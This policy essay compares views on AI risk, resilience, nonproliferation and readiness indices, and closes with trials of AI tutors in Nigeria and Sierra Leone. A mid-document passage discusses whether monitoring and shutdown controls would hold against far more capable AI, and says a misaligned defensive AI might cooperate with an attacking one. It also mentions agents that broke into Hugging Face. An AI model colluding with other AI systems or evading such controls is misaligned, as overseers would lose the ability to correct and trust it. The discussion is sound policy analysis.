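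Diffusion often requires people to reorganise their work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI use may be similarly shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

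A change that slow would suit the version of "readiness first" that is about order. But their argument applies better to jobs and productivity than to deliberate attacks. They acknowledged this in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, noting that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of changing an organisation. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well societies prepare.

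### Why they prefer resilience to limits on building AI

Governments do not know whether AI will remain an ordinary technology or become something people could lose control of. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that protecting against one possibility can make the other worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is ordinary, it concentrates economic and political power, one of the harms that worry them most. Encouraging open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt, spreads that power but might release a dangerous system. They doubt a compromise would work, and look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, in either case.

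That leads them to resilience, in which governments prepare for harm before it occurs. The measures fall into four groups:

- **Society in general:** protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
- **Capacity to respond:** more technical expertise in government, research on risks, transparency rules and AI literacy.
- **Direct protection:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
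- **Spreading AI more widely:** competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course on open models would be difficult because a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

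Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on how criminals use AI and joint projects between researchers who disagree about the danger. Researchers know little about criminal use, and the best-known incident database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover.

They reject nonproliferation, a term from nuclear diplomacy for limiting how many actors can obtain a capability. For AI, it includes licences to build powerful models, bans on open-weight releases and controls on exporting advanced chips. They think such limits will become harder to enforce because many organisations already publish their methods and training costs keep falling. Limits also create single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects them all, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s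 because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

The May 2026 essay replied to Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. He thought AI was abnormal because even its developers are surprised by what their systems can do. He thought this justified extraordinary rules, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

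Narayanan and Kapoor propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, they have little objection to officials evaluating models before release with companies' consent, and they consider American chip export controls modest.

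Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls were very expensive, but they could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that models anyone can use trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then online access to company models, then perhaps the publication of research. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls could fail all at once, and a country that had invested in nothing else would be unprepared.

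Advocates of resilience cite the internet as their main precedent. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down large shopping sites. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and patched software faster. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Anyone can download fuzzers, programs that have long found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders made better use of them than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems.

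The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer only finds a flaw, which a person must then exploit, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also carried out the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the change will not be smooth, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They would pay experts to attack those systems with AI assistance and report the weaknesses. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

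Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the low spending on resilience to the number of people who have to cooperate. In the United States, Congress has to pass laws and fund the work, agencies have to coordinate, and someone has to get information to thousands of local bodies. Decades of added procedures and veto points have slowed all of this. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, and the burden falls on firms that many people blame for the danger. If governments continue to neglect resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

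This explanation is convincing, but it weakens their recommendation. Resilience requires the state capacity they say America lacks, and much more of it than the measures they consider brittle. They also estimate that open models are only a few months behind closed ones. If attackers can catch up that quickly, a slow government will not protect its schools and hospitals in time, even with a sound plan.

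### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The group thinks this could happen within two to ten years, so it believes Narayanan and Kapoor are planning for conditions that may not last.

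The group says the other side's account of diffusion looked at the most careful institutions, when the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors already type treatment plans into chatbots without asking anyone. The group also notes that Grok, the chatbot on X, declared itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its makers briefly withdrew it, then put it back, and millions of people kept using it.

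These examples show that people will use AI before anyone has proved it reliable, but not that hospitals or factories have reorganised themselves, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion. The group has a better argument about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which it considers the most important adopters. An AI company is skilled at using AI and faces little regulation, so it can use a new model to speed up its own research almost immediately.

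The group questions whether the slow development of self-driving cars shows a limit to AI progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group argues that the cars took two decades because AI systems learned inefficiently from data, and that this could improve. A reader replied that evolution may have given teenagers abilities that AI systems would lack. The group also sees no reason why people should be close to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events. The group answers that human forecasting has kept improving since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it in the 1980s, but admits that nobody knows where the limit is.

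The most important disagreement for policy is about controlling AI without first aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a machine that misreads its instructions would fail early. The group agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, and might allow enough time to find something better.

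The group doubts that resilience measures would hold against a far more capable opponent. It compares them to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Intelligence agencies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks alignment should address the same concern for AI. Defensive AI would not help if it were also misaligned, since it might cooperate with the attacking system.

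The other objections concern doubtful or distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as more observations did for an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The group says that unknown facts could be just as decisive for nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't call speculative. It also notes that in early March 2020 many people thought a global coronavirus pandemic too speculative to worry about. One successful warning proves little, since other scares came to nothing, but the group claims only that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming safety. It adds that even if the danger is decades away, people will wish their predecessors had started earlier, as they do with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

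The group also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate the conflict over open models. It does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects company systems to become dangerous first. But it doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. It points out that a government would find it easier to tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

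### What both camps would do now

In July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. In it, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that nothing would be normal if such systems arrived within the next decade.

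The essay endorses several policies:

- **Alignment and control:** paying for research on alignment, while developing controls that would work even if that research fails.
- **Critical systems:** keeping current AI from running nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own.
- **Transparency:** making leading developers disclose their safety measures, with independent audits during and after training.
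- **Protection for critics:** strengthening protection for whistleblowers and giving independent safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
- **Government expertise:** hiring people who can follow the industry, evaluate models and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.
- **Diffusion:** helping useful AI spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible into everything.
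- **Secret progress:** watching for rapid gains inside companies and getting information about them to the public.

Most of these also appear among the "no regret" policies, and a ministry could start on them without deciding who is right about superintelligence. However, the two sides agree less about alignment than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful alongside other controls, while AI 2027 expects the other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

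The essay also gives a rough idea of what would change one side's mind, quoting Narayanan and Kapoor in a note as saying that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. They had already written that they expected AI research to be automated gradually, so evidence that models help build their successors doesn't settle the matter. Settling it would take AI research that needed hardly any people, followed by a large gain in abilities outside the laboratory.

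### Buying time to adapt

A middle position between permanent limits and open release is that society needs time to adapt after a capability appears and before everyone has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory, distinguishing changes to AI itself, such as withholding a model or training it to refuse requests, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from whatever AI exists. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences, and by one estimate 27% of climate finance goes on adaptation.

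Advocates of resilience doubt prevention mainly because AI is getting cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Restrictions that began with a few large firms would eventually have to reach small ones, and perhaps individuals. Restrictions also block good uses, since keeping virology out of a model to stop terrorists also prevents it from helping students and vaccine researchers with the subject.

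Bernardi and colleagues trace how the development of an AI system leads, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. Adaptation can make the harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the consequences (remedy). If someone used fake videos to mislead voters, a country could avoid it by making such interference a crime, defend against it with tools that show where a video came from, and remedy it in an extreme case by rerunning the election. They define resilience as the capacity to keep finding such risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work.

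In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policy aimed at the best model at any given time from policy aimed at a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. Reproducing an existing ability keeps getting cheaper, so preventing terrorists from ever obtaining a fixed ability, such as help with making a known virus, would need increasingly intrusive controls. Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

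A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting the ability earlier. Toner supports both, and thinks the buffer has already begun for AI help with making known pathogens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes basing how openly model weights are released on risk assessments and demonstrated safety, while investing in preparing society.

Toner concedes that she would not like the odds if several dangers arrived within a few years. She also says her argument covers misuse by people but offers little reassurance about systems that escape control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their method to loss of control, suggesting limits on automation in high-stakes jobs and powers to remove harmful AI decision-makers. But one defence they list is ensuring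 that AI acts as people wish even when nobody can supervise it. This is alignment, so a society that needs it is not relying on adaptation alone.

### An AI-assisted attack on a hospital

A criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital network could use AI to collect staff names, write convincing emails, steal a password and exploit an old flaw in the software. Several of these steps look innocent on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a similar example that a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. They would therefore put most of the defence in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

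| Measure | What kind it is |
|---|---|
| Restricting exports of advanced chips | Prevention |
| Delaying the release of a model that can find and exploit flaws | Prevention |
| Training models to refuse requests for attack code | Prevention |
| Using AI to scan the hospital's software, then patching the flaws | Resilience |
| Requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Resilience |
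| Installing backup power and rehearsing recovery | Resilience |
| Teaching staff to recognise suspicious emails | Skills training that also builds resilience |
| Teaching staff to summarise notes with a chatbot | Ordinary skills training |

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes making AI that actively defends networks a third part of American strategy, alongside chip controls and safe development. Prevention can hinder this kind of defense. A model that refuses every request to look for security flaws cannot help a hospital's engineers protect their network, while anyone with a copy of an open model can easily remove its refusals.

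The buffer, the time between the best model first showing a dangerous ability and criminals getting it, determines which measures are ready in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buffer is nine months. Email training takes two months, scanning and patching six, and replacing the old software eighteen. If the hospital starts all three as soon as the ability appears, it finishes only the first two in time. Delaying release by a year extends the buffer to twenty-one months, enough for all three. A forecast made a year before the ability appeared would give the hospital the same extra time without restricting anyone, provided the hospital acted on it. A backup power system that takes five years to install would be late in every case, so the hospital has to begin it before anyone has seen the dangerous model. American research agencies did something like this when they funded work to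 harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread.

The buffer also assumes that the danger comes from people who obtain a model after release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a company's own test. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more generally that rules aimed at release can miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use of AI. Delaying release would not help the victim of such an attack, though faster patching still would.

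### Resilience is only part of readiness

The chatbot course and the email course in the table might share a training budget, and both would count as AI readiness, but only the email course makes the hospital harder to attack. Resilience is mostly the part of readiness that helps a country withstand AI, plus the parts of governance that let it notice harm and respond.

In slides for the World Bank, based on his 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay with Kapoor, Narayanan recommends AI literacy as a way to spread the benefits of AI. He lists it with workforce training, open data and energy supply as things that become more valuable as automation increases. The essay also includes literacy among the measures that prepare a country to handle risks. A short course may help spread the benefits without doing much to prepare a country for the risks.

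A country could score well on AI adoption and still be fragile. If nearly every hospital, school and council used AI daily, but all of them bought it from one supplier, nobody had tested their networks, and staff had forgotten how to work without it, a model failure or an attack could disrupt services across the country. A poorer country with little AI might cope better with the same shock if its hospitals kept backup power and its officials had rehearsed a shutdown, although it would miss the benefits of AI and might have nobody able to investigate an attack.

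Adoption can also strengthen resilience. Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect defenders to learn from using AI, and a hospital that never uses it will struggle to scan its software as quickly as its attackers can. But a ministry that wants to count readiness spending as protection against catastrophe has to show results such as patched systems, tested backups and inspectors who can read an audit, not just the number of people who have used a chatbot.

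## What readiness indices and adoption data show

A ministry can estimate its capacity gap by looking up its country in an international index. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides these indices into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it responsibly. The two best-known readiness scores, from the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), both belong to the first group, so a high score is weak evidence that a country could withstand a serious AI failure.

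### How Oxford Insights scores a country

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) rates 195 countries on how far their governments can use AI to benefit the public. It groups 69 indicators into 14 dimensions and the dimensions into six pillars, each scored out of 100.

The report does not publish its pillar weights, but the weights in the table below reproduce its totals for Brazil and Chile to two decimal places. The table uses these weights to calculate the score for Egypt, which published an updated AI strategy in 2025.

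| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | Egypt's score | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | 10% | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, networks, data | 25% | 47.71 | 11.93 |
| Governance | Principles for AI, public sector practice, compliance | 15% | 67.50 | 10.13 |
| Public Sector Adoption | Trying out and scaling up AI in government, online services | 15% | 60.07 | 9.01 |
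| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skilled people, use by firms and researchers | 25% | 47.68 | 11.92 |
| Resilience | Social, economic, environmental and security risks | 10% | 61.14 | 6.11 |
| Total | | 100% | | 59.10 |

Egypt came 52nd in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index 2025. It got a perfect score for Policy Capacity, as did only Britain, Serbia and Australia, and Cairo Governorate celebrated this in *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. But Egypt scored below 50 for infrastructure and for the pillar that includes skills. Without the ten points from Policy Capacity, it would have come 72nd. To gain the same ten points from infrastructure, it would have to raise that score from 48 to 88, which is higher than every country's except the United States'.

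Policy Capacity is supposed to cover money and cooperation with other countries as well as published documents, but the documents seem to count for a lot. Türkiye scores 77, even though Iida and colleagues write that its strategy commitments from several years ago remain unfulfilled. Cuba, which has published a strategy, scores 46.50, while Switzerland scores 39.00.

Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the year it published its strategy, and its Policy Capacity score is now 50. Trinidad and Tobago, which had not published a strategy, scores 23. Jamaica would have ranked 107th with that Policy Capacity score, and to make up the difference it would have had to build enough infrastructure to raise its infrastructure score by nearly 11 points. Jamaica scores only 17 on Development and Diffusion, which a shortage of skilled people would lower.

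A strategy may still be a sensible first step. Iida and colleagues expect policy to lead to rules and infrastructure, and those to lead to wider use. A ministry can fairly treat a new strategy as a commitment, as long as it doesn't assume that the extra index points mean teachers have been trained.

### How the IMF and other bodies do it

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies with data as of 2023, and IMF staff last revised it in December 2024. It is the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each dimension is in turn the average of its indicators, of which there are 29 in all. The compilers first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1:

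(country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best country has 50 broadband subscriptions per 100 people and the worst has none. A country with 20 scores 0.4. If the leader later reaches 80, the country with 20 scores only 0.25. A country's score can therefore fall without the country getting any worse, and a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a country is 40% ready.

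The averaging also produces some odd weights. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, so each one, including the number of fixed telephone lines, makes up 2.5% of the total. Human capital has eleven, so the share of people with social protection makes up only 2.3%, though it might matter a great deal if AI displaced workers. Regulation has two or three, depending on how one counts them, so a survey question about whether the law adapts to digital business makes up at least 8%. Only one of the 29 indicators, a count of scientific publications and patents, concerns AI directly.

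IMF staff acknowledge that the institutional requirements for using AI across an economy are still uncertain and that several indicators in their AI Preparedness Index record people's perceptions. They also say the index shouldn't be used for ranking. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies, including India* nevertheless reported that India ranked 72nd and China 31st.

UNESCO released its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. It covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Dozens of governments have used it, and each gets a report on its own gaps instead of a ranking. This makes the results hard to combine or compare across countries.

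*Adopting and governing AI in government*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scores central governments on their answers to a survey about their AI strategies, oversight bodies, and use of AI in operations and services. The scores come closer to measuring practice, but they rely on what governments report about themselves, and Germany and the United States have no score because they didn't take part. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) added a broader index of national AI capabilities, partly to track how far countries have carried out its AI recommendation.

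### The gap between rich and poor countries

On the IMF's scale, Singapore scores 0.80, Denmark 0.78 and the United States 0.77. China scores 0.63, India 0.49, Sri Lanka 0.43 and Bangladesh 0.38. infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024) reproduces the IMF's explanation that many poorer countries lack the infrastructure or skilled workers to benefit from AI. They also have fewer high-skilled jobs, so AI will probably disrupt them less at first.

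Oxford Insights reports averages by region, which range from 81.51 in North America to 29.12 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Averages by income are more useful here, so the next table combines the Oxford scores with the income groups used in *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) for countries that appear in several indices. Each country counts equally, regardless of population.

| Pillar | Average of 41 high-income countries | Average of 13 low-income countries | Gap |
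|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 71 | 21 | 50 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 73 | 30 | 43 |
| Governance | 77 | 42 | 35 |
| AI Infrastructure | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Development and Diffusion | 48 | 18 | 31 |
| Resilience | 61 | 32 | 29 |
| Total | 63 | 27 | 36 |

The gap is largest in Policy Capacity, where a government can probably also close it fastest. Rwanda has already closed it, scoring 73 for Policy Capacity and 79 for Governance, both above the high-income average. But it scores 34 for infrastructure and 29 for Development and Diffusion, roughly half the high-income averages. A donor who saw only Rwanda's policy scores might conclude that the country was ready.

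Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, argues that higher income "is not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness". He found mostly weak correlations between income per head and the innovation scores in several indices. But the weakest, 0.01, is from Stanford University's comparison of 36 countries. The correlations are 0.59 and 0.70 for the innovation scores from Oxford Insights and the IMF, which cover most of the world. Income doesn't determine a country's score, as Rwanda shows, but it matters a good deal when the sample includes the poorest countries.

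These gaps support spending on readiness in poor countries, but they don't show how much readiness is enough, which "readiness first" must specify if it means dealing with readiness before future risks. The United States leads the Oxford index with 88 out of 100, and Iida and colleagues don't say whether 88, or 60, would be enough.

### How stable the ranks are

Oxford Insights published its 2025 index in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because the scores and rankings contained errors. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the original ranks. The correction moved Vietnam from 57th to 45th, the Philippines from 49th to 43rd, and Taiwan from 26th to 31st, although none of them had become noticeably more or less ready between the two versions. Most of the Philippines' gain came from its Governance score, which rose from 70.84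 to 83.34.

Asia Business Daily's *Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* was based on the December table, which ranked China 6th and South Korea 8th. The corrected table ranks South Korea 5th and China 8th, so the headline was wrong. The corrected report is still inconsistent, because its text gives Australia a total of 73.11 but the pillar scores at the back add up to 75.73.

The method also changed between editions. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 index focused on AI in public services and had 40 indicators in three pillars, with equal weights throughout. The changes in rank for Spain, which rose from 31st to 13th, and for Jamaica therefore reflect some mixture of what each country did and what Oxford Insights changed, and the ranks alone can't separate the two.

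Rankings also depend on how the pillars are weighted. Switzerland is 26th in the corrected 2025 index and Serbia is 40th. If all six pillars had equal weight, Serbia would lead by 65.9 to 65.4, because its perfect Policy Capacity score would count for more. The IMF's staff, by contrast, got equivalent results when they combined their indicators with a different statistical method.

Different indices can rank the same country very differently. Levy Yeyati compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, which fell to 0.33 when he added two more that focus on governance and responsible AI. India's best and worst ranks across the seven were 61 places apart, China's 31, Estonia's 30 and the United States' only 4. Some of the disagreement arises because the indices cover different countries, years and subjects. But even the scores for innovation and research, which are meant to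 measure much the same thing, had an average correlation of only 0.58.

The Oxford Insights and IMF indices agreed most closely, at 0.93. Levy Yeyati writes that the Oxford Insights index measures whether a government could deploy AI now, while the IMF's measures whether a society could cope with the disruption. He describes the IMF's index as being about social safety nets and whether people can appeal against decisions by algorithms, but its indicators include nothing on appeals and give social protection less weight than telephone lines. The two indices probably agree because both reflect general development, such as schooling, broadband and competent administration. The comparison used an older edition of the Oxford Insights index, and scores from the 2025 method may agree less closely with the IMF's.

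Levy Yeyati also complains that countries "invest for the index", publishing glossy strategies and opening showcase institutions because these raise their scores. He gives few cases in which a ranking clearly caused the spending, and he is promoting his own index. Governments do have an incentive to chase scores, though. Jamaica's strategy probably cost less than the computing capacity that would have earned it as many points, and Oxford Insights invites governments to send in evidence of their work for the next edition.

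### Whether the scores measure protection

Of the six Oxford pillars, Resilience comes closest to measuring preparation for a severe AI incident. Iida and colleagues define it as managing the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI use, which "includes actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security". The pillar's single score therefore covers retraining, energy use and national security. The report doesn't list the indicators behind the score, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from preparing for attacks or loss of control.

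Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's respectable ranking to Australia and New Zealand having AI safety institutes and belonging to the international network of such institutes. Kenya, the network's only African member, ranks 18th in the world on Resilience with a score of 70.74, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. South Africa has much better infrastructure but scores 40.81. Network membership probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't show that a Kenyan hospital would recover from an attack faster than a South African one.

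Here too, the evidence consists mostly of documents. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries have AI strategies in place or under development. Of these, 13 commit to monitoring risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Only Namibia has published ethical guidelines. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 have someone doing the monitoring. Iida and colleagues list no rehearsed shutdowns, tested backups or faster patching of flaws among the achievements they credit to Resilience.

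Still, a separate pillar is better than none, because it shows which countries use AI heavily without having prepared for its risks. The United Arab Emirates scores 97 for Public Sector Adoption and 43 for Resilience, and Thailand scores 86 and 37. But the total score hides this gap because Resilience has a weight of only 10%. With a Resilience score of zero, the Emirates would fall only from 19th to 28th.

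Researchers could test a readiness score by checking whether high-scoring countries suffer fewer or milder AI harms. Neither Iida and colleagues nor the IMF's staff do this, and it would be hard to do well. Countries that use more AI have more chances for it to go wrong, and journalists in rich countries report more of the failures, so a simple comparison might find that readiness goes with more incidents. Researchers would need to count harms per use, or compare how quickly countries recovered from the same attack, and few countries collect such figures. Ministries therefore don't yet know whether a rise in the rankings means better protection.

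### What people and firms do with AI

Surveys of AI use avoid some of these problems because respondents report what they do. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, based on an unchanged Census Bureau question. That is fast growth for a business technology, though nearly four in five firms still don't use AI. The question doesn't distinguish a firm with one chatbot subscription from one that has reorganised itself around AI, so it is a poor guide to diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

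Government plans for AI can be far ahead of its daily use. The Philippines scores 84.50 for Policy Capacity, and its science department plans to invest 2.6 billion pesos in AI projects by 2028. Reynaldo Lugtu, who runs a digital consultancy there, told Cruz that AI "remains abstract" in remote provinces and small businesses, where it exists more in press releases and pilot projects than in daily life. He blamed poor connections and weak digital skills, and recommended more public education and AI systems that use local languages. His account is an impression rather than a measurement, and he sells help with digital projects, but it fits the country's low scores for infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion.

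Some researchers now survey public employees instead of ministries. Public First's *Methodology* describes an online survey of 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, 42% of them office or operational staff without management duties. These workers can report whether AI is used in their own work, which a strategy cannot show. With about 300 respondents in each country, a national percentage could be off by nearly six points either way from sampling alone. The ten countries include India, South Africa and Brazil but none of the poorest, where the capacity gap is likely to be widest.

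Less information is available about training than about use, and much of it consists of targets. Kazakhstan wants to teach AI skills to a million citizens, and the president of Uzbekistan wants to train five million "AI experts" by 2030. Bhutan aims to build the digital skills of 400,000 people by 2029. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, is more specific. It aims to give 20,000 secondary school students and 3,000 teachers access to AI applications, along with training. It will be easy to report how many people enrol in these programmes, but harder to report what they can do afterwards.

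AI courses are also scarce. The OECD has found that only a small share of training courses have any AI content, which suggests that adults who want to learn about AI may struggle to find a course. But a count of courses leaves out what people learn from colleagues, employers or chatbots, and it doesn't measure the quality of the courses, which the trials of training can address better.

Countries with higher AI readiness scores almost certainly have higher productivity, but this would be little evidence that AI readiness itself raises productivity. The IMF's index consists largely of schooling, research spending, broadband and effective government, all of which made countries richer before chatbots existed. To isolate the effect of AI readiness, researchers would have to compare similar countries or firms before and after one of them invested in it.

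### Whether missing skills are the main constraint

Advocates of readiness often assume that a lack of skills holds people back and that training would improve their position at work. Labour market data only partly support this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, tracks American payroll records. Its results, updated in August 2026, show no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

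If employers mainly lacked people who could use AI, one might expect them to compete for recent graduates in these jobs. One explanation for the opposite result is that AI now does many of the routine tasks that firms used to give beginners, such as writing simple code or answering standard customer questions. Iida and colleagues report the same worry about firms that no longer want to hire junior staff.

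There are other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before chatbots became popular, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software development is among the most exposed jobs, so a slump in technology hiring would look much like an effect of AI. The Stanford economists partly address this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. But a firm could still have cut its software team more than its sales team for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers might also be postponing junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, and if so, the gap would reflect their forecasts more than what AI can do today.

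Each explanation calls for a different policy. If beginners lose out because they can't use the tools, a course could help them. If firms have less work for beginners, a course mainly changes which of them gets the remaining jobs, and a government would do more good by paying for apprenticeships or protecting incomes. If the cause is interest rates, hiring should recover as they fall, whatever the government does about AI.

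The loss of junior jobs could also widen the capacity gap. Readiness in FE News' sense goes beyond AI literacy, and people mostly acquire it by having a job. A country could teach every teenager to use a chatbot and still run short of experienced auditors, engineers and inspectors in ten years, because too few of those teenagers got a first job where they could learn the work.

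## What trials of teaching, training and AI assistance found

A government that puts AI readiness first will spend much of the money on courses, tutoring and retraining. The break-even test assumed that $100 million spent this way would bring $300 million in benefits, and trials can show whether that is realistic. In the best trials, a lottery decides who gets the programme, so the people who get it and those who don't should be alike in ability, wealth and motivation. If those who got it later do better, the programme is probably the reason.

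Education trials usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Most programmes achieve less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 trials in which the median effect was 0.10.

### AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

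In June and July 2024, the World Bank tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Pupils of about 15 volunteered, and a lottery gave 657 of them places in the programme and left 671 with their ordinary lessons. The chosen pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor, and teachers walked around the room to keep pupils on task.

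The invited pupils finished 0.24 standard deviations ahead in English, 0.31 ahead in knowledge of AI and 0.14 ahead in digital skills. They also scored 0.21 higher on their schools' English exam. This result is more persuasive because the schools ran the exam independently and it covered the whole year's work.

However, about 36% of the invited group and 50% of the comparison group never took the final test. If the comparison pupils who missed it were mostly strong ones, the programme would look better than it was. De Simone and colleagues checked this by discarding scores from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had the same share missing, and the effect stayed positive. But leaving out the largest school cut the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) confirms that other analysts could recompute the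 results, though that doesn't solve the problem of the missing pupils.

The comparison group also got no extra teaching, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gain, since human teaching in large groups usually adds little, but they would like a trial comparing the chatbot with human tutors.

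A trial in Sierra Leone dealt with the problem of extra time by using the chatbot within normal lessons. The trial, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils, in 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, pupils in half of the classes were to spend two of their four weekly periods working in pairs with Gemini, Google's chatbot, in a mode designed to ask questions instead of giving answers. The other classes continued as usual. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training, and an outside company wrote and administered the tests.

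The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more, but with only 48 classes, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 pupils took the final test, and dropout was unrelated to which group they were in.

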